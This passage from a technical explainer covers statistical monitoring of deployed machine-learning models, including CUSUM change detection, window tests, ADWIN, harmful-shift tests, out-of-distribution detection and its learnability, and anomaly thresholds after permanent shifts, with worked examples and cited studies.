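Setting h to ln 10,000, or about 9.2, limits false alarms to one per 10,000 observations. The table gives the approximate delay for this and two other choices of h.

| Observations per false alarm, at least | Threshold h | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 | 55 | 221 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 18 | 74 | 295 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 28 | 111 | 442 |

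Reducing the false-alarm rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million increases the detection delay by only half, but a shift a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as long to detect. The length of the delay in real time depends on how fast data arrive. Collecting 295 observations takes about five hours at one reading a minute and most of a year at one a day.

The formula is a first-order approximation. With a more accurate approximation, a threshold of 9.2 for a shift of one standard deviation gives a false alarm about once in 64,000 observations. An owner who can accept one in 10,000 could lower the threshold to about 7.4 and cut the delay to about 15 observations.

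*Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) credits Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986) with establishing that CUSUM is optimal, meaning that it has the shortest average delay in the worst case among all rules with the same limit on false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same bound to detecting when a language model begins to make things up. Under a simplified normal model, it estimates a gain of about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of one) from 33 signals. That is seven times the gain from a shift of one standard deviation, so it would take fewer than three tokens to accumulate 9.2 nats.

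These results assume that the owner knows both densities. The owner can estimate f₀ from old data, but has no data from f₁ before the change. Suppose the owner tunes CUSUM to a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is a quarter of that. After the change, each reading adds 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 on average, so the sum still tends to fall. The alarm then takes about 1,400 observations, compared with fewer than 300 if CUSUM were tuned to the real shift.

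One remedy is to estimate the new mean at each step from the readings since each possible date of change, and to use the best-fitting estimate for f₁. *Quickest Change Detection* reports that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, this method has the same detection delay as when f₁ is known. However, the simple recursion no longer works, so the computer has to go back over stored readings at each step.

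### Comparing two windows of data

A two-sample test compares a window of reference data with a window of recent data. It doesn't require a probability density, which is hard to write down for a customer record with hundreds of columns. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one column at a time. For every possible value, it computes the share of each sample below that value, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If half of the reference incomes fall below 40,000 but only 30% of recent ones do, the statistic is at least 0.2. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares the averages of many functions of the whole record, so it can detect a change in how columns vary together even when each column's own distribution stays the same.

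The window length determines how long it takes to detect a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in the mean at the 5% significance level, each window needs about 16 observations if the shift is one standard deviation and about 250 if it is a quarter of a standard deviation. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images from a source the model had not trained on. Detection generally improved with window size, though one test had high detection rates at 16 images and another needed larger windows to detect more than a few of the shifts. Their timings exclude the wait for the images to arrive, which is the longest part of the delay in many systems.

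Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing each new window of 50 observations at the 5% level gives a false alarm about once every 1,000 observations, even if nothing changes. The problem is worse if the owner recomputes an ordinary confidence bound after every observation. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with a bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked it continuously, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. They instead use wider bounds that remain valid however often they are checked.

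In industrial-scale datasets, ordinary features of the data can make a test useless. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and ran five tests on it. A fast version of MMD detected 80.4% of the strong changes, with false alarms in 3.2% of unchanged stretches. The column-by-column KS test raised an alarm on every stretch, changed or not, because the table included identifier columns. The researchers had sampled the reference data differently from the recent data, so the identifiers always differed. The weak changes altered the target value in fewer than 0.6% of rows, and neither MMD nor the next-best test could reliably tell stretches with these changes from unchanged ones.

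### Adaptive windows and the error rate

A fixed window is always a compromise, since a short one misses small shifts and a long one is slow to fill with new data. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, lets the data set the length. It works on a stream of values between 0 and 1, such as a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one:

- Add the newest value to the window.
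- Consider ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁ values, and compare the two averages.
- If the gap exceeds ε for some cut, report a change and drop the oldest values until no such gap remains.

In its basic form, with n values in the window and a confidence setting δ, the limit is

ε = √((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2)

The window grows while nothing changes, which makes the averages more precise, and shrinks to the recent data after a change. Suppose it holds 1,000 predictions with an error rate of 10%, and δ is 0.01. If the error rate jumps to 40%, the gap exceeds the limit after about 80 more predictions. If it rises only to 20%, detection takes about 2,400 predictions. A CUSUM tuned to that rise, with its threshold at 9.2, detects it after about 207. ADWIN is slower because it requires no assumptions about either error rate and uses a conservative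 bound.

Monitoring the error rate directly measures what the model's owner cares about, but it requires the true outcomes, or labels, which can arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives some typical examples. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, a subscription service counts a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a loan default comes months after the decision to lend. If a bank makes 100 loans a day and learns each outcome after a year, the 207 outcomes cover only about two days of lending, but the alarm comes a year late.

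Labels may also be scarce. If the bank learns the outcome of only one loan in twenty, it needs about 4,140 loans to collect 207 outcomes. The known outcomes may also be unrepresentative, since a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's error rate by using a second model to guess the labels of many unlabelled cases, then using a few true labels to correct the resulting estimate. Suppose the monitored model's error rate on 10,000 cases is 6% when measured against the guessed labels. On 200 cases with true labels, its error rate is 11% against the true labels and 7% against the guesses. The guesses therefore understate the error rate by 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 10%. The correction makes the estimate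 right on average even if the second model is poor, and the limit on false alarms still holds. But the method helps much less when labels are late than when they are scarce, because it needs some true labels, drawn at random from the current cases, in every period.

### Harmless shifts that raise alarms, and harmful ones that do not

A test on the inputs needs no labels, but its alarms may not indicate a drop in the model's performance. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud classifier on the first 60% of a public set of card transactions and tested it on four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. KS tests found a significant shift in 53.7% of the 376 features in the first window and 70.2%, 61.4% and 64.9% in the other three. The classifier's ability to rank frauds above honest transactions did not fall significantly in any window.

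Sample size explains part of the contrast. With this many transactions, a KS gap of about 0.006 is enough to be significant at the 5% level for a single feature. A gap of that size means that the shares of transactions below some value differ by 0.6 percentage points. Some gaps were far larger, up to 0.225, and the ranking still held up.

The same shift harmed another model Ozechi tested, an isolation forest, which is an anomaly detector that learns from transactions without fraud labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. Part of this drop may reflect the fall in the fraud rate from 4.32% to 3.75%, since a smaller share of alerts tends to be correct when fraud is rarer. Still, whether a shift is harmful depends on the model as well as the data. This single data set cannot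 show how often large input shifts are harmless.

The opposite case is a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, like the one in the loan book. D in the delay formula is zero for a monitor that checks only inputs, so no number of observations is enough to detect the shift. Pullu and colleagues use a public collection of artificial streams of this kind, in which P(y|x) changes at known dates.

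Adding the model's own predictions to the monitored data doesn't help detect a pure concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same. A fixed model computes its predictions from the inputs, so the joint distribution of inputs and predictions stays the same too. The tests of Pullu and colleagues could detect changes in these streams because the data included the true classes. The researchers say that in real deployment the model itself produces the label. With such labels, the tests would miss a pure concept shift.

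### Tests for harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should go off only when the model's expected loss has risen by more than its owner can tolerate, rather than whenever the data changes. Their test computes an upper bound on the model's loss under the old distribution and a lower bound on its average loss since deployment, and it raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The loss must have known limits, as an error rate does, but the distribution can change in any way. If the rise never exceeds the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm stays below a level δ that the owner chooses.

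The guarantee makes the test conservative. In one simulation with 1,000 old labelled cases, the upper bound on the old error rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test would raise an alarm only once the lower bound on the new error rate was about 7.5 points above the old measured rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay depends inversely on the rise in loss, so the most damaging shifts raise an alarm soonest on average.

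Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. Of several plainly visible kinds of distortion, only shifting and otherwise displacing the digits consistently harmed the network's performance, though this is arguably the mildest kind to a human reader. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently made the model's prediction sets omit the correct label too often.

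The running average responds slowly to a change when a model has worked well for a long time. If 10,000 predictions had an error rate of 10% and the rate then doubles, the average since deployment passes 15% only after another 10,000 predictions. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, though on average at least 1/δ observations apart.

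### Estimating the damage without current labels

Some recent work tries to infer from the inputs alone whether a shift is harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) presents a detector for networks that learn to make predictions for new tables of data from a small set of labelled rows. It was the only detector in the comparison that caught harmful shifts on most data sets and also gave no false alarms on most. It did give false alarms on a minority, including one set of bank records and one of diabetes records. In a controlled test, it raised no alarm for small harmless shifts but did for larger harmless ones. The paper describes these errors as a realistic limit for a monitor without access to labels.

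Leest and colleagues start from the cause of the shift. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening falls. Two different causes can produce the same figures. Subscribers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the data pipeline may have failed to match some subscribers with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case those subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

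Each of the standard ways of estimating performance without new labels assumes one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old subscribers with low activity, which is right if people have really changed. Optimal transport pairs new records with similar old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which is right if only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score:

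| Cause of the lower activity | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the records did not match, even assuming that performance had not changed gave a smaller error (0.09) than importance weighting. When both causes were present, that assumption gave a smaller error (0.06) than either method.

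They propose recreating the observed changes on old data with known outcomes. Engineers use the pipeline's logs to identify which records failed to match, introduce the same fault into the old data, and reweight those data to resemble the current population. They then run the model and measure its performance. Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much repairing it would improve performance. In experiments with simulated faults in real data sets, separating the effects of faults from those of population changes generally improved the estimates. Because the method relies on logs to identify faults, engineers can mistake an unlogged fault for a change in the population. Without new outcomes, the method also cannot show whether subscribers with the same true listening habits have become more likely to leave.

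### After the alarm

An alarm means that recent data fit the old distribution poorly. CUSUM, for example, compares "no change" with "a change that began at some date and has lasted until now". Neither hypothesis includes an end date, so an alarm doesn't show whether the change is temporary. A single reading ten standard deviations too high adds 9.5 nats to the CUSUM statistic and can set off the alarm by itself, even if it is a typing error. As with the emergency calls, any early clue to how long the change will last has to come from its cause.

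If the owner keeps updating the sum after an alarm, it also shows when a disturbance has ended. Once readings return to normal, a CUSUM tuned to one standard deviation falls by about 0.5 per reading, so a sum of 9.2 is back near zero after about 18 readings. This takes longer after a long disturbance. After 1,000 shifted readings, the sum is about 500 and needs nearly 1,000 normal readings to drop below the threshold.

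After a permanent shift, a monitor that still uses its old reference will keep raising alarms. For example, if the owner of a CUSUM monitor resets its sum to zero after each alarm, a lasting rise of one standard deviation in the mean of daily data triggers about 20 alarms a year. If the mean then rises by another standard deviation, the only sign is that alarms come about every 6 readings instead of every 18, which staff who have learned to ignore the alarms are unlikely to notice.

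A moving reference, which compares each window with the one just before it, has the reverse fault. It raises an alarm while a sudden shift passes through the windows and then stops, whether or not the model still works. It can also miss a slow trend. If a mean rises by 0.001 standard deviations per observation, neighbouring windows of 50 observations differ by 0.05 standard deviations, far below the standard error of 0.2 in that difference. After 2,000 observations the mean has moved by two standard deviations, and the monitor may never have raised an alarm. Replacing the reference once, after a confirmed shift (re-baselining), stops the repeated alarms without this weakness, but it treats the new data as normal, possibly before anyone has checked the model on them.

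## Recognising a single unfamiliar input

A monitor on a stream can show that the data have changed, but not which inputs are new. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection decides whether each input is of a kind that the training distribution did not produce. The detector computes a score s(x), accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise rejects it, often by passing it to a person. Builders can set λ from familiar data alone, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of them.

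### Single inputs, whole streams and wrong answers

Researchers report two measures of a detector. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

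A single input gives much less evidence than a stream. Almansour and Tonguz, who tested windows of aerial images, also scored the images one at a time. Six scoring methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77, and at the usual threshold they accepted 83% to 88% of the images from the new source as familiar. If the scores from each source are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.77 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. Single scores then overlap heavily, but a window of 16 images is usually enough to detect a gap of that size.

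OOD detection also differs from error prediction, which estimates whether the model's answer is wrong. A classifier can get a familiar kind of input wrong, for example by mistaking a blurred cat for a dog. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured both abilities on 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but with different training methods. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for three scores.

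| Score | Right against wrong answers, familiar images only | Correctly classified familiar images against unfamiliar ones | Misclassified familiar images against unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in its top answer | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM, which uses statistics from all layers of the network | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

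GRAM is no better than chance at detecting the classifier's errors on familiar images, but it separates familiar from unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right. The classifier's confidence is good for detecting errors, but it often fails to distinguish hard familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### New classes and new conditions

An input can be unfamiliar in two ways, and a classifier should reject one kind but normally still label the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Neither label is right, so the classifier should reject the image. If the image is a cartoon of a cat, one of the labels is right, and the user would normally want it. In the OOD literature, the airplane is a semantic shift and the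 cartoon is a covariate shift. The second term is used more loosely here than for the loan book, because the cartoon may be a kind of input that the old data did not contain.

Almansour and Tonguz kept only the classes that both of their image sources share, so the new images came from an unfamiliar source but showed familiar classes. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% on familiar images to 84.4% on the new source. If a perfect detector had rejected every image from the new source, it would have discarded more than five correct answers for every wrong one.

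Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a collection of outlier images, a method known as outlier exposure. The network got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes in new conditions fell by more than 10%. The researchers also point out that engineers design networks to give the same prediction when conditions change, which makes predictions a poor way to detect such a change.

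Benchmarks differ on whether familiar classes in new conditions count as familiar. The "full-spectrum" evaluation in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) counts them as familiar, while Almansour and Tonguz count them as unfamiliar. The difference matters most when the shift is permanent. If a factory replaces its cameras, every later image differs from the training data. A detector that rejects all of these images permanently stops automatic inspection, even though the products are the same.

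### Confidence, distance and density

Most scores use the classifier's outputs, its internal features or a model of the inputs themselves.

A classifier computes one number fₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The maximum softmax probability turns the logits into probabilities and takes the largest:

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σ꜀ exp(f꜀)

The energy score instead uses the overall size of the logits, with a constant T that the builder chooses:

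E(x) = T log Σ꜀ exp(f꜀/T)

Suppose one image has logits of 5, 1 and 0 and another has logits of 2, −2 and −3. The differences between the logits are the same for both images, so both have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.976. At temperature T = 1, their energy scores are 5.02 and 2.02, so a threshold between these scores can reject the second image and keep the first.

Distance scores use the features h(x), the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis score compares them with the mean features μ꜀ of each class:

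s(x) = −min꜀ (h(x) − μ꜀) Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class means, and it scales the distance in each direction by the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input 3 units from the mean has a squared distance of 9 if it differs only in the first feature and 0.09 if it differs only in the second.

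Logits are weighted sums of the features, so they omit any part of the features that the weights cancel out. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of confidence scores, because an unfamiliar image with confident logits scores as familiar, whatever else its features contain. Distance scores can use the omitted part, but in the paper's benchmarks their performance varied most between convolutional networks and transformers, the two main architectures for images.

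Density scores can identify unfamiliar inputs without a classifier. A generative model estimates the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, and the detector rejects any input whose log p(x) is low.

### The failure of density scores

Density looks like the most direct measure of familiarity, but around 2018 several groups found that deep generative models can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Li and colleagues cite Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues among them, for a paper called *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

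One explanation is that the densest region may contain almost no data. Take 1,000 independent measurements, each normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The point where all are 0 has a density e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical sample, because the squares of a typical sample's values add up to about 1,000. Yet practically no sample falls near that point. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed testing whether an input is typical, not just whether its density is high. According to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) rejected this explanation as implausible. They argued that very small errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failure, even if the two distributions do not overlap.

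Li and colleagues argue that even the exact density of the familiar data, p(x), would be the wrong quantity to use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and the denominator alone generally gives no information about the ratio. In their example, familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.86, since it is the same at −2 and +2. A model centred far below zero describes the familiar data very badly but achieves an AUROC of 0.92, because it ranks higher values as more unfamiliar.

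The same conflict appears in real features. Deliberately worsening a density model of ImageNet features steadily improved its OOD detection, so a better density model need not be a better detector. This result doesn't offer a replacement method, because nobody can choose a less accurate model that detects better without knowing where the unfamiliar data lie.

### Recent benchmark results

How well a detector works depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on a model that relates images to text, with ImageNet as the familiar data. On photographs of textures, its AUROC was 96.7%, and at the usual threshold it accepted 18% of the unfamiliar images as familiar. On NINCO, a set of images more similar to ImageNet's, from which people had removed any that showed ImageNet objects,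 its AUROC was 84.2% and it accepted 61%. The detector's designers reported these figures themselves, so an independent test might well give worse results.

Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on their 56 classifiers and found that none was consistently best. The detector with the best average rank came only about fifth on a typical classifier. The type of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard training method, and fell slightly beyond it.

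In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that, on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were best at detecting unfamiliar images close to the familiar ones. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for images further away. On fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores measured the error in reconstructing the features from a simplified description of them. The researchers could also predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from the geometry of its features, without any unfamiliar data. The shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single one. They tested the shortlist only when transferring from one convolutional architecture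 to another.

Some published scores reflect faults in the test data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector of unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the network had been trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly classed them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

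### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Benchmarks cover only the unfamiliar data that their builders chose. Fang and colleagues studied when a detector can learn to handle all the possibilities, and their argument starts from these premises:

- The learner receives n labelled inputs from the familiar distribution and none from the unfamiliar one.
- Inputs in use are a mixture. A share π comes from the unfamiliar distribution, and the learner does not know π.
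- The learner chooses a rule h from a fixed set H, such as all the rules that a given network can express. A rule assigns each input to a known class or to an extra class, "unfamiliar".
- The risk R(h) is the rule's expected loss on the mixture.

A situation is a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and a value of π. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if some procedure, choosing rule hₙ after n inputs, satisfies

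E[R(hₙ)] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n)

in every one of them, where inf R(h) is the lowest risk within H and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The procedure need not become perfect. It has to approach the best rule in H, at a rate that holds for all the situations together.

Two distributions overlap if some inputs could come from either. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them, so every rule makes mistakes there. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting the whole region as familiar causes errors on 0.1% of all inputs, and rejecting it causes errors on 9.9%. If 60% are unfamiliar, accepting causes errors on 6% and rejecting on 4%, so rejecting is better. The training data contain no information about the share of unfamiliar inputs, so no procedure can approach the best rule in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that detection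 with overlap is not learnable if the candidate rules include one that makes no errors on familiar inputs and another that makes none on unfamiliar inputs.

Even when the two distributions don't overlap, detection is provably unlearnable if three conditions hold together: H has a finite VC dimension, there is no limit to how many inputs its rules can accept, and for every input H contains a rule that rejects it. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Ordinary classification is learnable when the VC dimension is finite, because the training data include examples of every class. In detection, the learner has no examples of one class, and a finite sample leaves gaps that could belong to either distribution.

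Further assumptions make detection possible again. For the neural networks in the paper, detection without overlap is learnable by a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition only formally, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions. If the number of possible familiar distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, H contains a rule that is close to best both on familiar inputs and against every unfamiliar distribution under consideration.

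In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which an upper limit on the number of training inputs needed for a given accuracy is known in advance. Under non-uniform learnability, the procedure draws inputs until it has enough, and the number needed may depend on the unknown distribution. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for distributions that do not overlap.

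| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
| A known degree of smoothness in either distribution's density | Yes | Yes, if the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
| A convex familiar region (without dents or holes), in two or more dimensions | No | No |
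| A convex familiar region, and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | No |

One detector accepts an input only if it is within a distance τ of a training input. If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is wider than τ, no unfamiliar input can be that close, so the detector never accepts one. It also rejects familiar inputs that are more than τ from every training input, but these become rarer as the training data grow.

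The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever H contains a perfect rule. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A model's owner can't check for this gap using familiar data alone, because its width depends on where the unfamiliar inputs will be. After a permanent shift, the new inputs keep arriving, so the owner can measure their distance from the old ones, but by then the detector has already been making decisions about them.

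### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues object to detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Confidence scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They consider this a flaw in the whole approach that a better scoring formula cannot fix.

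Their experiments show that scores based on a classifier's confidence or its features can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them even though they are familiar. Confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. At the usual threshold, confidence scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar, on average across 14 networks. In another test, researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score, which is computed from the network's features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

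To estimate how much information the features contain, they trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It beat the detectors, but even for the largest network its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult test set. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong a claim because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The gap between the detectors and the linear classifier is better evidence for their case. Much of that gap came from features irrelevant to the particular unfamiliar data, and selecting the best features for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

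Some detectors look for unfamiliar inputs by measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters. Collecting more familiar data does not help them, because this uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, and the detectors could not flag the unfamiliar inputs that would still exist.

Balachandran replies that his finding complements this criticism, because the limit that Li and colleagues describe remains even after a benchmark's builders correct its labels. His corrected tests support their criticism. In 19 clean settings, a linear classifier with labels for both kinds of input had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched its performance.

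The results for GRAM weaken one part of the criticism, because that score does not confuse difficult familiar images with unfamiliar ones. But GRAM still measures only whether a network's internal statistics are unusual, so the objection to distance scores also applies to it. Whether an input comes from a different distribution is also not always what a user needs to know. In the factory with new cameras, every image comes from a different distribution, and the owner needs to know which classifications are still right.

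### When unfamiliar inputs become the majority

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and rejects 80% of unfamiliar ones. If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, it rejects

0.05(1 − π) + 0.80π

of all inputs. The unfamiliar share of what it accepts is 0.20π divided by the total share accepted. Neither the detector nor its AUROC changes in the table below, only the mix of inputs.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Rejected | Unfamiliar share of accepted inputs | Familiar share of rejected inputs |
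|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 0.2% | 86% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 13% |
| 60% | 50% | 24% | 4% |

A common policy is to let the model handle accepted inputs and send rejected ones to people. With 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are unfamiliar, reviewers receive 575 cases. At three minutes each, that is about 29 hours of work, or a day's work for four people. If 60% are unfamiliar, reviewers receive 5,000 cases, which take 250 hours and need more than 30 people. With only the original four reviewers, the backlog grows by more than 4,000 cases a day. They might eventually clear it if the shift is temporary, but not if it is permanent.

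Before the shift, reviewers mostly clear false alarms, because six out of seven rejected cases are familiar ones the model could probably have handled. Afterwards, nearly all rejected cases are new, and reviewers may have no established procedure for them.

Meanwhile, the number of unfamiliar inputs that the model handles without review rises from 20 a day to 1,200. If they belong to new classes, the model gets them all wrong. The owner could lower the threshold to bring the reviewers' load back to 575 cases, but the model would then accept even more unfamiliar inputs. Even if all 575 cases were unfamiliar, the model would accept the other 5,425 unfamiliar inputs, or 58% of everything it accepted.

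A rejection rate of 80% is also optimistic for new inputs that resemble the old ones. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* rejected only 39% of the NINCO images. At that rate, with 60% of inputs unfamiliar, reviewers would receive about 2,550 cases a day instead of 5,000, and 49% of the accepted inputs would be unfamiliar. Reviewers can therefore receive fewer cases because the detector is missing more unfamiliar inputs.

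The owner can have people check a random sample of accepted inputs for unfamiliar ones that were missed. A daily sample of 50 would contain about one unfamiliar input every ten days before the shift and about 12 a day after it.

The reviewers' answers also provide labelled examples of the new inputs, which the detector lacked at first. Li and colleagues tested a network whose extra class for unfamiliar objects was trained on cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its familiar classes. An extra class therefore helps only when future unfamiliar inputs resemble the examples. This is more likely after a permanent shift, when the same new kinds keep arriving. The examples should include unfamiliar inputs from the random sample of accepted cases, because the old detector could already recognise the ones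 it rejected.

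## When anomalies become the normal case

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually protects another model that performs the main task, whereas an anomaly detector is used on its own. It learns what normal data look like, and people treat whatever deviates as a possible fault, attack or illness. This is useful as long as unusual readings are mostly harmful. After a permanent shift, the detector can flag harmless readings because they differ from the old data, and it can miss harmful ones that look normal.

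### How a detector learns what is normal

Builders train the detector on data they believe contains few or no anomalies. The detector then gives each new input an anomaly score. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. After training on normal inputs alone, it usually reconstructs abnormal ones less accurately, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. An isolation forest splits the data at random values and gives high scores to inputs that it can separate from the rest in a few splits.

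The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Builders who have labelled faults can adjust the threshold to catch them. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) points out that without labels the choice is subjective. A threshold set from normal scores alone limits false alarms, but builders won't know what share of faults it catches.

Suppose a sensor takes 10,000 normal readings a day, which follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Faulty readings have the same spread around a mean of 5, and the alarm threshold is 3. The table shows what happens if the mean of the normal readings rises while the faulty readings stay the same.

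| Rise in the normal mean | False alarms a day | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 1,587 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 9,987 | 0.24 |

If there are ten faults a day, the old threshold catches nearly all of them in every row. About 10 in 24 alarms are real before the change, but only about 10 in 1,600 are real after a rise of two standard deviations.

The AUROC of 0.98 shows that faulty readings are still easy to separate from normal ones and that the threshold is in the wrong place. Raising it to 5 brings false alarms back to 14 a day, but the detector then misses half the faults. If the faulty readings had also risen by two, the new threshold would catch 98% of them, as the old one did. An owner with no recent examples of faults cannot tell which case applies. In the last row, a higher threshold can't help because the normal readings have moved past the faulty ones.

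A fall in the mean is harder to notice. If the mean drops by two standard deviations, false alarms occur about once a year. A fault that adds 5 to the reading now raises it only to 3, so the detector misses half of these faults.

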